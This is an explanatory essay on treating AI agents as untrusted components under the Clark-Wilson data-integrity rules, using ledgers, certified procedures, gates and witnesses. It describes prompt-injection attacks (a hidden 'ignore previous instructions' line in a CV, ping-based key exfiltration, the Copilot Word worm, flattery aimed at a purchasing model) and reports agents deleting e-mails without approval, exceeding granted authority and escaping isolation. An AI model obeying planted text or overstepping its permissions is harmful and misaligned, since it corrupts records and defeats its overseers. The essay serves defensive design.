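# The AI Model as an Untrusted Component in Workflows That Protect Data Integrity

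## Integrity rules designed for fallible and dishonest clerks

Data integrity means that records change only in permitted ways and remain correct. It is a standard aim of computer security, as is confidentiality, which means that records stay secret from people with no right to read them. A firm can lose either without the other. A thief who copies the customer file breaks only its confidentiality, and a clerk who alters a figure in a published price list breaks only its integrity. Anderson, Stajano and Lee, in *Security Policies*, call the two aims duals, because confidentiality constrains who can read a message and integrity constrains who may have written or altered it.

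A more exact definition of integrity has been hard to agree on. An American federal glossary of 1976 defined it as the state in which computerized data match their source documents and have not been altered or destroyed. That definition was too narrow once computers routinely processed and restructured data, but 66 specialists who met in January 1989 to discuss the subject did not agree on a replacement (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*). The field did have procedures to draw on. Accountants had spent centuries learning to keep books correct when clerks make mistakes and sometimes steal, and a 1987 paper turned that practice into rules for computers. Those rules have a new application now that firms give clerical work to AI models, which also make mistakes and can end up working against the people who run them.

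A large language model predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from the text so far. By itself it produces only text. *Sapien* (2026) defines an agent as such a model paired with tools, which are functions that gather information or cause side effects such as a bank transfer. A control program called the harness gives the model the task and the results so far, the model outputs the next tool call, and the loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the AI model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components to make something people can use. This distinction matters for record-keeping because the safeguards go in the other components.

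In a prompt injection, a model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were its user's instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. David C attributes this weakness to the fact that models only continue a sequence of tokens, and nothing inside them separates instructions from data.

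### Ink, corrections and double entry

Before computers, employers told bookkeepers to write in ink and to correct mistakes by adding a new entry instead of erasing the old one. The ledger therefore preserved both the mistake and its correction, and any trace of erasure suggested fraud.

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two accounts, as a debit in one and a credit in the other. When a customer settles a debt of $100, the cash account gains $100 and the account of what customers owe loses $100, so an error in either entry shows up when somebody adds the columns. Anderson and colleagues note that in all but the smallest firms, different clerks keep the two books, which have to balance every month, or every day in a bank. A clerk who wants to hide a theft must then falsify a colleague's book, so most frauds need at least two people.

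David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, started from these habits in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). The American Defense Department had already published criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, which dealt mainly with keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about whether their records are correct, and that they need different mechanisms.

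Their example was a firm's purchase of goods, from order to payment. Suppose a firm has $10,000 in cash, all of it the owners' money, and buys 40 chairs at $50 each. A buyer places the order, a storeroom clerk records the arrival, an accounts clerk records the supplier's invoice for $2,000, and a cashier pays it. Recording the invoice raises both the value of the stock and the firm's debt to suppliers by $2,000. Paying it lowers both that debt and cash by $2,000. After each step, the assets equal the debts plus the owners' stake, with $12,000 on each side after the invoice is recorded and $10,000 after it is paid.

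### Protected records and the programs that may change them

Clark and Wilson sorted everything in such a system into data and procedures. Records the integrity policy protects, such as the ledger balances and the stock record, are constrained data items, or CDIs. Data it does not protect are unconstrained data items, or UDIs, and may hold any value. A figure that somebody types and an invoice that arrives by e-mail are both UDIs.

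A transformation procedure (TP) is a program that people have certified to take CDIs from one valid state to another. Only TPs may change CDIs. For example, a "record invoice" TP must post both halves of the entry or neither. An integrity verification procedure (IVP), an idea derived from balancing the books, checks that all CDIs are in a valid state when it runs.

The firm decides what counts as "valid". For the chairs, the conditions would include that assets equal debts plus the owners' stake, and probably that every payment matches an order, an arrival and an invoice. Clark and Wilson supplied none of these conditions, and readers complained that a "model" ought to be more complete. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) published the debates of a meeting held in October 1987 to test the proposal. It also included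 a reply in which Clark and Wilson relayed the suggestion that "framework" might be the better word.

### The nine rules

Five of the rules concern certification, in which people judge that a procedure is right for its application. Four concern enforcement, which the system then carries out mechanically. The rules are easiest to understand when the two kinds are interleaved, because most of the enforcement rules preserve something that people have certified.

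- C1: Every IVP must properly establish that all CDIs are valid at the moment it runs. Without a sound check nobody could tell a correct ledger from a corrupt one, and the firm would have no known good state to start from.
- C2: People must certify every TP. Given valid CDIs, it must leave valid CDIs behind. The certifier also lists the CDIs for which this judgement holds, since a program that is right for supplier accounts may be wrong for the payroll.
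- E1: The system keeps the list from C2 and lets nothing except a certified TP change a CDI, and then only a CDI on that TP's list. This takes away the text editor and the database console, with which a clerk could otherwise set any balance to any figure.
- E2: The system keeps a further list that says which user may run which TP on which CDIs, and refuses every other combination. Young, in *The Clark-Wilson Model*, writes each entry as a triple, (user, TP, {CDI set}). An ordinary access list ties a person to a file, so it could say only that the cashier may write to the ledger. The triple lets the cashier write to it through "pay invoice" and in no other way.
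- C3: People must certify that the triples achieve separation of duty, the division of a sensitive operation into steps that different parties must carry out. The purpose is to keep any one person from ordering, receiving, invoicing and paying.
- E3: The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP. If the buyer can log in as the cashier, the triples divide nothing.
- C4: People must certify that every TP writes enough information to an append-only CDI, the log, for someone to reconstruct the operation later. The log does the work that ink did on paper.
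- C5: A TP that takes a UDI as input must, for any possible value of that input, either perform a valid transformation or perform none. Outside data enter the protected records by this route alone. "Record invoice" turns what the clerk typed into a proper ledger entry or rejects it.
- E4: Only a person with authority to certify a procedure may change the lists that govern it, and that person may not run it. Otherwise a programmer could write a TP that pays the programmer, approve it and press the button.

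The workshop's group on auditing wanted to cut three of the nine rules, E1, C3 and E4, as special cases of E2. Its reason for cutting E4 was that the authorisation lists are themselves records which only a TP should change. This works if the designer remembers to protect the lists, but E4 does seem to be the rule people leave out. Young's teaching version, for example, has five certification rules and only three enforcement rules. A user who can edit the lists can authorise anything, so a system without E4 or an equivalent gets very little protection from the other eight rules.

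### Why the records stay valid

Clark and Wilson justified the scheme with an argument by induction, the form of proof that establishes a starting case and then shows that each step preserves what held before it. Write V(s) for "the records in state s are valid". The argument has three premises:

1. The starting state is valid: V(s₀).
2. For every TP *T* and every input *u*, if V(s) then V(*T*(s, *u*)).
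3. Every change to the records is one complete run of one TP.

The state after the first run, s₁, is valid because s₀ was. The state after the second run is valid because s₁ was, and so on for any number of runs. V therefore holds after every run, regardless of who ran the procedures, in what order, or with what motive, even if a clerk is careless or dishonest. However, V covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down.

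The difficulties in this argument are all in its premises. V(s₀) depends on the IVP working correctly, and therefore on rule C1 and the people who certified the check. A firm can also start with no data. In their reply to the workshop, Clark and Wilson observed that an empty system is valid by definition, since it has no data to be corrupt, and that TPs could take over from there.

The second premise depends on C2 and C5, and therefore on human judgement about programs. This is the weak point of the argument, because one wrongly certified TP can break V on its first run, and the damage carries over into every later state. TPs are certified on the assumption that the records they start from are valid, so certification doesn't guarantee what they do to invalid ones. Members of the workshop concluded that a system may need special correcting TPs to restore it to a valid state.

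The claim that every change is a run of a TP depends on E1, which in turn depends on the operating system and the database. The workshop's group on granularity warned that TPs will not work without a trusted base, and named "superzapping" as an attack that succeeds without one. The name comes from an IBM utility that edits storage directly, bypassing the application's controls.

The same premise requires TPs to run one at a time, or at least to produce the same result as if they had. Halfway through "pay invoice", the debt has fallen but the cash has not, so the records are briefly invalid. Suppose two payments start together, $2,000 to the chair supplier and $500 to a printer. Both procedures read a cash balance of $10,000. One writes back $8,000, and the other then overwrites it with $9,500. The debts have fallen by $2,500 but cash has fallen by only $500, so the ledger is off by $2,000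 even though both programs were correct. Clark and Wilson left this problem to the database, since most database systems could already give concurrent transactions the same result as running them in sequence.

Some participants at the 1987 workshop doubted that the induction was sound for anything but toy systems. The spokesman for the group on assurance said there were "lots of toy systems that seem to look secure" and asked for full-scale demonstrations. The group also seriously doubted that a combination of well-formed transactions is itself well formed, and many experts at the workshop considered composition the most difficult step. The induction answers this doubt in the narrow sense, because a sequence of steps that each preserve V also preserves V, but the doubt is more serious when applied to V itself. A purchase takes days, and for much of that time the chairs are in the storeroom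 and the invoice is in the post. Requiring a complete set of documents would make every purchase in progress invalid, but loosening the conditions to admit half-finished purchases may also admit abandoned or fraudulent ones. Another working group described how auditors handle this problem. They take a snapshot, set the incomplete transactions aside as suspense items, and check those items against a second and a third snapshot until everything from the first has been matched.

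### From judgement to mechanism

Clark and Wilson wanted to move as much as possible from certification to enforcement. Certification is laborious, error-prone and specific to each application, and people must repeat it whenever the program changes. The enforcement mechanism, which stores triples and refuses any operation they don't include, is the same for every application, so its builders have to get it right only once.

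How far the shift can go depends on what the certifier is judging. A second paper by Clark and Wilson, *Evolution of a Model for Computer Integrity*, which Ruthberg and Polk included in their proceedings, divides the certification of a TP into two judgements. The first is whether the program does what its specification asks, which includes whether the running code corresponds to the source code. The second is whether the specification corresponds to the real process, such as whether a depreciation program uses the correct method of calculation. Software can do much of the first. At the same workshop, Maria Pozzo and Steve Crocker described a filter that examines a candidate program and determines whether it manipulates only the CDIs it is supposed to, and does so consistently with the integrity policy. It is much harder to see how software could decide whether a specification suits the firm,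 since that takes knowledge of the firm.

Enforcement also depends on people to fill in the lists. Clark and Wilson conceded in their reply to the first workshop that these lists are far more complex than a secrecy label on a document, and they asked that a system restrict rather than permit when someone has set a list improperly. People must also register users, validate TPs and set up the separation of duty, and they can get any of these wrong. Clark and Wilson thought that ways of automating these functions would probably be the most important further contribution to their model, so that correctness would depend "less and less" on human judgement and reliability.

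### Books that balance and books that are true

Records are internally consistent when they agree with one another and externally consistent when they agree with the world. Young illustrates internal consistency with a bank, where the funds at the start of the day, plus deposits, minus withdrawals, should equal the funds at the end. Clark and Wilson's definition of integrity requires both, and they treated external consistency as the final test. They pointed out that copying the stock's recorded value correctly onto the balance sheet makes little difference if the stock record shows the wrong number of items.

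The rules handle fallible and dishonest clerks very differently, as two bad entries in the chair purchase show. In the first, the accounts clerk mistypes the invoice, so stock would rise by $2,000 but the debt to the supplier by only $200. Rule C5 blocks this because the typed figures are a UDI, and "record invoice" must reject any UDI it cannot turn into a valid change. Rule E1 stops the clerk from bypassing this check, because the clerk has no other program that can write to the ledger.

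If one clerk has all four permissions, the clerk can invent a supplier, order 40 chairs from it, record their arrival, record an invoice and send $2,000 to a private bank account. Every procedure runs correctly on valid records. In the books, stock rises by $2,000 and cash falls by $2,000, as in the honest purchase, so the books still balance. A check for matching documents also passes, because the payment has a matching order, arrival record and invoice. The stock record is false, however, because the storeroom holds none of the 40 chairs it lists.

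A procedure inside the computer cannot find that discrepancy, because all its evidence came from the clerk. The defence in the rules is C3, enforced by E2 and E3. A storeroom clerk who has no part in the payment must record the arrival, so the fraud needs that clerk's help. Clark and Wilson called separation of duty an indirect way of dealing with external consistency. It has several people, preferably with different motives, report on the same event, and relies on the difficulty of getting them all to tell the same lie rather than on comparing a record with a chair. They also described it as probably the least well understood part of their model.

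The integrity verification procedure (IVP) compares the data directly with the outside world. Wilson, reporting for a working group at the first workshop, gave the example of an inventory system, whose IVP might include both an internal balancing procedure and a count of the storeroom's bins, done by a person. Clark and Wilson had received the comment that the only reason to run an IVP after the first time is a lack of trust in the rest of the method, and they agreed. Firms with good controls still hold an annual audit, and Clark and Wilson saw a second, separate procedure as a cross-check that a wrongdoer would also have to subvert. The auditing group went further and proposed that the system stamp each constrained data item (CDI) with the time of its last IVP, because confidence in a record falls as time passes since its last check, which would not happen if the premises of the induction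 were certain.

Internal and external consistency can be checked only for suitable data. Ledgers have a tight internal structure, so a procedure can test whether a change preserves it. Clark and Wilson contrasted ledgers with an essay on market opportunities, which has no columns to add up. For such a text they fell back on attribution, an unforgeable record of who wrote and changed it, with the author's name as the main assurance of quality. External checks are also limited, since a forecast of the weather or an election can't be compared with the outcome until the day arrives. Clark and Wilson suggested that their approach may be most effective only where an external reality is part of the context.

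### Trust, error and malice

Anderson and colleagues define the trusted computing base as the set of components, including people, whose correct functioning is sufficient to enforce the security policy, or as those whose failure could cause a breach of it. In computer security, then, a component is trusted if its failure can break the policy, and untrusted if the policy holds whatever the component does. Being trusted doesn't imply being reliable. A badly written TP is still trusted, and it is dangerous because the policy depends on it. An honest clerk with forty years' service may be untrusted, because the policy doesn't depend on the clerk's honesty.

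Whether a component is called trusted also depends on the policy. For keeping the books in balance, the accounts clerk is untrusted, and the trusted components are the TPs, the operating system and database beneath them, and the people who certify programs and keep the lists. For recording the number of chairs in the storeroom, the clerk who records arrivals is trusted until somebody else counts the chairs. Ravi Sandhu argued at the 1989 workshop that trust should be a yes-or-no property relative to a purpose, and that only people's confidence in that judgement varies by degree. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation held that trust itself comes in degrees. Sandhu's usage is more convenient for design because it requires designers to specify what a component is trusted to do.

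If a language model enters data in place of the accounts clerk, an engineer who treats it as untrusted must ensure that the protected records stay valid whatever text the model produces. David C reaches a similar position in discussing prompt injection. He advises concentrating on deterministic safeguards, built without language models, that constrain what the system can do, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

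Clark and Wilson meant their rules to work against both error and fraud, which place different demands on a check. A party that makes honest mistakes isn't trying to get them past the check, so a firm can sample past work, estimate how often errors occur and plan accordingly. Two people who count chairs independently will also seldom arrive at the same wrong number. An adversary chooses its actions with the checks in mind. It keeps the false invoice just below the sum that needs a second signature, and it behaves well while its work is being sampled. A check that stops 99 typing errors in 100 may stop none of an adversary's entries, because the adversary can stick to the kind of entry that the check misses.

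This is why the words "for any possible value" in C5 matter so much. A procedure that satisfies them protects the ledger's balance equally well against error and fraud, so nobody has to determine which one caused a given entry. Separation of duty, by contrast, protects against error as long as the parties are independent, but it protects against fraud only if they also refuse to conspire.

A language model can switch from acting like a fallible clerk to acting like a dishonest one in the middle of a task. It may misread $2,000 as $20,000 on one invoice, then encounter a hidden line on the next that gives a new bank account for the supplier, and from then on act for whoever wrote that line.

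## Is the model a procedure, a user or a source of raw input?

A firm could fit a language model that takes over the accounts clerk's work into the Clark-Wilson rules in three ways. It could let the model write the new balances to the ledger file, which makes the model a transformation procedure (TP). It could register the model as a user allowed to start only certain TPs. Or it could treat the model's text as an unconstrained data item (UDI), like an invoice that arrives by e-mail. The firm has to certify the model itself only if it uses the model as a TP.

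### The model as a procedure

Many people already in effect use models as TPs when they give an agent a spreadsheet, ask for a change and save whatever it returns. Rule C2 would require somebody to certify first that the agent always produces valid records when given valid ones.

This is manageable for an ordinary program. "Record invoice" might use a few dozen lines of code to add one amount to both the stock and the debt to the supplier. A reviewer can read the code and see that both sides will rise by the same sum for every invoice. A model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody knows how to work out from them what the model will write for every possible ledger and instruction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists verification, the assessment of whether a system works as specified, as a research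 problem.

Tests can't replace the missing argument. In September 2026, the analyst firm Signal65 ran Claude Fable 5.1 on 280 agentic jobs. The model completed 276, including all 160 in the category the firm calls governed data. At 95% confidence, 160 successes in 160 jobs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.9%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million jobs without a failure, and the next version of the model would need three million more. The calculation also assumes that future work resembles the test, which stops being true once an attacker chooses the input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that attackers have repeatedly bypassed defences that rely on the model's own robustness, with little extra effort.

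C2 is harder to meet with a model than with an ordinary program, although certifiers of ordinary programs make mistakes too. A reviewer who finds a fault in "record invoice" can point to the line and correct it. With a model, the reviewer sees only the bad output, and retraining the model to remove it may change what the model does elsewhere. Some narrow uses avoid this problem. If the model's whole input is one of 50 product codes, and the software always takes the most probable output, somebody can try all 50 and certify the resulting table, which isn't possible with free-text invoices.

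### What models do to documents

In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that in effect tests models as TPs. It has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten editing tasks.

Every task comes with its inverse. In VentureBeat's accounting example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by expense category. A new session, with no record of the split, then gets the files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers don't need people to write reference answers. A parser turns both versions into structured data, and a program scores their similarity. Laban told VentureBeat that the models have no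 indication of whether a step is forward or backward. A full run is ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and the model also has 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant files in its context.

The researchers tested 19 models from six companies. On average, the documents had lost half their content by the end. For the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4), the loss averaged about 25%. The researchers considered a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scored 98% or more. Python code was the only domain in which most models reached that threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, reached it in 11 of the 52 domains.

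A few interactions, in each of which the score dropped by at least ten points, accounted for about 80% of the total loss. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice in a ledger. Comparing column totals exposes a missing payment but not a changed date or payee.

Because the losses are so uneven, a short trial is a poor guide to a long run. The top model scored 96.8% after one round trip. If each trip kept the same share of the content, ten trips would leave 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%. The observed score was 80.9%, which implies a loss of about 2.1% per trip instead of 3.2%. Part of the gap probably arises because the average mixes easy documents with hard ones. Suppose that half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 6.4% per trip. The average after one trip is still 96.8%, but after ten it is about 76%, because the easy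 half stays intact. Damage also slowed in longer runs. The constant-rate estimate therefore overstates the average loss, but a firm with one ledger may lose more than the average if that ledger is among the hard documents.

The round-trip method measures whether content survives, not whether an edit was any good. If the model files a hotel bill under office supplies and the merge later puts the bill back in the ledger, the score doesn't change. A model that returned every file untouched would score 100%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* clarifies that the measure of corruption didn't include task completion. It describes the benchmark as a stress test, with little human checking between steps and a simplified harness. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions and for Python at under 1%, and says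 that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. Those remedies are all outside the model, so the clarification fits Clark and Wilson's approach quite well.

Newer models make fewer mistakes. Laban told VentureBeat that OpenAI's GPT models had risen from below 20% to around 70% on DELEGATE-52 in 18 months, and that models would soon saturate the benchmark if this continued. In Signal65's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 invented answers to 0.7% of the questions whose answers weren't in the documents, compared with 7.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Other late-2026 results are less encouraging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including those two, met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on editing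 Word files. Many still failed at single operations, and the strongest scored lower when a task combined several edits. *DocOps* (2026) describes agents that finished the edit they were working on but broke formulas, validation rules or protected text elsewhere in the file. Error rates will probably keep falling, but C2 requires a reason to believe that no valid ledger will come out invalid, rather than an acceptable error rate.

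### The model as a user

A model can be registered as a user without anyone understanding how it works. A model that handles invoices could have an entry for "record invoice", covering the stock and supplier accounts, on the list of triples that rule E2 requires, and no entry for "pay invoice". If the model then outputs a call to "pay invoice", the system refuses it, whether the model misunderstood the task or a supplier's file contained a hidden instruction.

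The system has to enforce the list, because a list that exists only in the model's prompt is much weaker. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their user-granted authority in 19.2% of runs. It also describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which e-mails to delete and wait for her approval, but the agent started deleting them. Her instruction had apparently been lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. If the agent had held a triple for "suggest deletion" and none for "delete", the system could have blocked the deletions even after the instruction was lost.

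The procedures on the list also have to be narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. A procedure that can only renumber pages couldn't have done that. Putting a command line or a database console on the list restores the free access that rule E1 took away, and even a harmless-looking command can be too broad. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before many commands but not before "ping", a command that tests network connections. Instructions hidden in a code file led the model to read secret keys and put them into the address that "ping" looks up, and the lookup sent them to the attacker. That attack targeted secrecy, but a ledger procedure that accepts any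 argument has the same weakness.

Narrow procedures seem to help with honest mistakes as well. In the DELEGATE-52 experiments, when models were given general tools for running code and reading and writing files, the loss of content grew by an average of 6%. Laban said this was because models can't reliably write programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, and fall back on rewriting whole files. He recommended tightly scoped tools, such as functions that move entries within a ledger, and such a function is a TP once somebody has certified it.

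Rule E3 requires the system to authenticate the model like any other user. The harness should hold the password, because a model with the password in its context can output it. Even then, a successful login shows only which model sent the request, not whose instructions it was following.

Fixed lists don't suit every job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that traditional permissions belong to programs with a set purpose, whereas an agent gets its task in ordinary language and the task may change while it works. An invoice clerk's duties are stable enough that someone can write the triples in advance. For a general-purpose assistant, a list long enough to cover every task would permit a lot of harm during any one of them.

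### The model's output as raw input

The triples determine which procedures a model may start. The model also writes each procedure's arguments, such as a supplier number and an amount. Rule C5 covers these arguments because the model's text is a UDI. The certified program that applies C5 to a model is a gate. It accepts or rejects what the model proposes before any protected record changes, and it must either turn the text into a valid change or make no change.

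Suppose the model reads the invoice for the 40 chairs and proposes "supplier 118, order 5021, $2,000". The gate looks up order 5021 and confirms that it went to supplier 118, that the storeroom has recorded 40 chairs, and that the firm hasn't already recorded an invoice for them. It multiplies 40 by the agreed $50 and compares the result with the proposed amount. Then it posts both halves of the entry itself. Because the model proposes only one amount, it can't make the two halves disagree. If it had misread the amount as $20,000, the comparison would have failed and the ledger would not have changed.

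A gate that rejects bad text is easier to certify than one that repairs it, because the certifier has to judge every kind of repair the gate attempts. For example, "2.000" means two thousand in German number formatting but two in English, so a gate that applies the wrong format to a supplier's figure can turn $2,000 into $2.

Some software for AI data processing offers less than C5 requires. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting database users declare conditions on model-generated values and choose what happens when a value fails. DROP discards the record, ABORT ends the whole query, and CONTINUE passes the record on anyway. A gate for a ledger could use DROP or ABORT, but with CONTINUE it would only give warnings.

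A model can be both a user and a source of raw input, as a human cashier can. The cashier's login determines which programs the cashier can run, but the figures the cashier types are still UDIs. When a model calls a tool, the system checks the tool's name against the triples, and the gate checks the arguments. The system needs both checks because a model could supply valid arguments for "pay invoice" without being allowed to pay invoices, or be allowed to record invoices and still get the amount wrong.

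In the ledger task from DELEGATE-52, the model produced the new files itself, so it could drop or change any entry. With a gate, the model would output only a number and a category for each entry, such as "57, travel". For a ledger of 200 entries, the gate would check that every number from 1 to 200 occurs exactly once and that every category is on the firm's list. An ordinary program would then copy the entries into their files. The amounts, dates and payees would never pass through the model's output, so the model couldn't corrupt them. It could still choose the wrong category, such as office supplies for a hotel bill. Some tasks don't divide this neatly because the model's text is the product, as when the job is to rewrite a recipe or a story.

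### The argument for the gate

Write G(s, u) for the state after the gate has dealt with the model's text u, and keep V(s) for valid records. The main argument for treating the model as untrusted then has these premises:

1. The records start in a valid state.
2. The gate is right for every possible input: for every text u, if V(s) then V(G(s, u)).
3. Only the gate writes to the protected records.

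The records therefore stay valid whatever the model emits, whether by mistake or on purpose. This is Clark and Wilson's induction with the model's text as the input. The argument has no premise about the model, because "every text" already includes the worst text any model could produce.

The conclusion also holds for a model that learns from rejections. Like a dishonest clerk who sees an error message and tries another figure, a model can respond to a rejection with a new attempt, and it may be able to do so thousands of times a day, but each attempt is just another text u. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, has machine-checked theorems that represent the model as an arbitrary strategy that can depend on chance and on everything the model has observed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same position more generally and makes no assumption about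 whether the model is misaligned or contains a backdoor. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) traces its defence partly to Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions and separation of duty.

It is hard to write a program that handles every possible input correctly. A gate that refuses amounts above $2,500 may still accept negative amounts, and an invoice for minus $2,000 would then cancel a real debt. An honest clerk would rarely enter a negative amount, but a model working against the firm might try one early on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the gate's task to that of an operating system's kernel, which has to handle any call from a hostile program safely. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a scheme for combining security controls on agents, therefore counts the correctness of its validators as part of the trusted computing base.

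The same premise rules out a gate that asks a second language model whether an entry looks all right, since nobody can certify the second model for every input either. *PerMIT* has the same problem, because its guarantee for the agent's actions assumes that whoever confirms an item intends that exact item. *PerMIT* acknowledges that a language model acting as the verifier can violate this assumption. A model may write the gate's code, provided someone else can establish that the code is correct.

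The requirement that only the gate writes can fail even when the gate works perfectly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that can do this may also be able to reach a firm's database server directly, so the machines and accounts around the gate need to be secured as carefully as its code.

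Still, these premises are about ordinary software, which people can read, test and sometimes prove correct, and they still hold if the model is replaced. But they don't ensure that the work gets done, since a gate that rejects everything would satisfy them and leave the suppliers unpaid.

### Valid and right

An entry is valid if it meets the firm's written conditions. It is right if it also matches what happened and what the firm wanted. The argument for the gate shows only that entries are valid.

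The misfiled hotel bill is valid but wrong. In a medical example from Lee and colleagues, a query standardizes each patient's recorded sex as "Male" or "Female". A program can guarantee that the value is one of those two words. To judge whether the word is correct for the patient, Lee and colleagues use a second model that examines the first one's reasoning, and that check can err. *CONTINUITY* states the general point: "Integrity is not semantic correctness." *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that traces the authority behind an action and each of its fields, but does not claim that this makes the task correct.

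More conditions help when the firm has another record to compare, as with the order and the arrival of the chairs, or when it can demand evidence along with the output. There may be no other record of what the hotel stay was for. Prose is even harder to check, because changing one fact can make distant sentences false. A paper edited to report 90 participants instead of 900 may still call its sample large, and the document can still be well formed. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether models carry such changes through a scientific manuscript, and the strongest system missed roughly 30% of the hard cases.

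A model can also make a harmful choice among valid options. Suppose three approved suppliers quote $50, $54 and $61 for a chair, and the gate accepts an order to any of them. Forty chairs would cost between $2,000 and $2,440. The most expensive supplier may have won by filling its brochure with flattering text aimed at the model. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation and notes that it can work even if the model doesn't mistake the text for a command, because the model has to read the text to decide. The paper considers a judgment sound if no change to irrelevant data would alter the decision. A gate can't check this from a single proposal, because the condition also covers what the model would have decided given other versions of the brochure. The gate does limit the overpayment, here to $440. The firm could have the gate accept only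 the cheapest quote, but if it also cares about comfort or delivery dates, someone or something has to exercise judgment.

A series of valid steps can do more harm than any one of them. If orders above $2,500 need a second signature, the model can place five $2,000 orders for chairs without one. The chairs arrive, the invoices match and the cashier pays. The firm then has 200 chairs and no cash for wages, even though V held after every step. A thief could make the harm harder to notice by having the model change a supplier's bank account number, wait for a payment and then restore the original number.

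The remedy is to make the history part of the protected state. If the gate keeps a running total and refuses unsigned orders beyond $4,000 a month, it will reject the third order. A rule that payments go only to accounts at least 14 days old would stop the quick switch of bank details. Any limit that a program can compute from past entries can become a validity condition, but someone has to think of it first, and some harmful series of entries will look exactly like the legitimate entries of a busy month.

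The gate can check little in a free-text field beyond its length and characters. If an invoice record has a line for remarks, for example, nearly any remark is valid. The remark may mislead a person who reads it later, or it may carry instructions to another model. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, reports that hidden text in a Word document can make Microsoft's assistant alter the figures in a report and copy the hidden text into the finished file, which then spreads it to the next document. A remark in the ledger could spread in the same way. The balances would remain valid as long as every model that read the remark also had to go through a gate, but this would not protect a summary for the manager or an e-mail to a supplier. A firm can replace many of these fields with a list of codes. Where it needs prose, it can store the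 text as a UDI beside the protected records and make sure that no procedure relies on it.

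## Checking each output instead of trusting its producer

A gate can check more of a proposal if the model must submit evidence with it. For the invoice, the gate met rule C5 by checking the amount against the order and the delivery of the chairs. Some tasks have no second record to compare, but their correct answers come with evidence that a short program can test. Computer scientists call this evidence a witness and the program a checker.

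### A number and the reason it is right

Suppose a model has to find the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46, the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder. It answers 2. A program can confirm that 2 divides both numbers, but so does 1. To show that 2 is the greatest, the model adds two more numbers, 47 and −9, and the checker computes

47 × 46 − 9 × 240 = 2162 − 2160 = 2.

Any number that divides both 46 and 240 also divides the two products, and therefore their difference, which is 2. So no common divisor can be larger than 2. The checker needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its numbers.

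A wrong answer fails at least one half of the test. If the model answers 4, it can write 4 as 94 × 46 − 18 × 240, but 4 doesn't divide 46. If it answers 1, it can't write 1 as a sum or difference of multiples of 46 and 240, because every such sum or difference is even.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, give the general definition. For an input x, a certifying algorithm returns an output y and a witness w. Write φ(x) for "x is an acceptable input" and ψ(x, y) for "y is correct for x". The checker evaluates a predicate W, a condition that is either true or false, for which the following must hold:

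for all x, y and w: if φ(x) and W(x, y, w), then ψ(x, y).

In the example, x is the pair (240, 46), y is 2 and w is the pair (47, −9). W requires that y divide both inputs and equal the combination that w describes. McConnell and colleagues also require, informally, that W be trivial to evaluate and that the implication have a simple proof. Like the argument for the gate, the implication has no premise about the producer.

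The condition φ(x) is easy to forget. Suppose a firm keeps a register of recorded invoices, sorted by number, and a model reports that invoice 731 isn't in it. Its witness is the position of two neighbouring entries, 728 and 735. The checker reads only those two entries and accepts the report, since 731 would have to be between them. But if somebody has appended entries out of order, 731 may be on the last page, and the witness proves nothing. The checker depends on the firm's transformation procedures (TPs) to keep the register sorted, and, like the TPs, it needs to start from valid records.

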